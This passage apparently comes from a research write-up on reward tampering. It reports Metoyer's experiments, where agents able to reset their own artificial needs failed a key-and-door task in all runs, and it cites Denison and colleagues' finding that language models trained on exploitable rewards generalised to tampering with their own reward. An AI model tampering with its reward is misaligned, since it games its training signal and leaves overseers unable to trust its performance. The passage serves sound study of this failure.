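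Metoyer's agents could reset their artificial needs at will, and they usually failed a key-and-door task that the best policy would still have solved. In a second environment, agents with the reset action solved the task in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it. Their choices remained close to random, so they had not settled on a clever plan for tampering. In a simplified version of the original task, Metoyer calculated that tampering was worth at most 0.048 more than the best route without tampering, but the trained agents still lost most of the available reward.

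Limited learning can therefore produce tampering that harms the task much more than an ideal agent's would, and a learner that doesn't tamper may just not have found out how yet. Metoyer also cites a finding by Denison and colleagues that is more relevant to planning. They trained language models in environments with exploitable rewards, and the models sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. A habit of giving high grades in one task would not explain that, but a general habit of exploiting whatever is available might.
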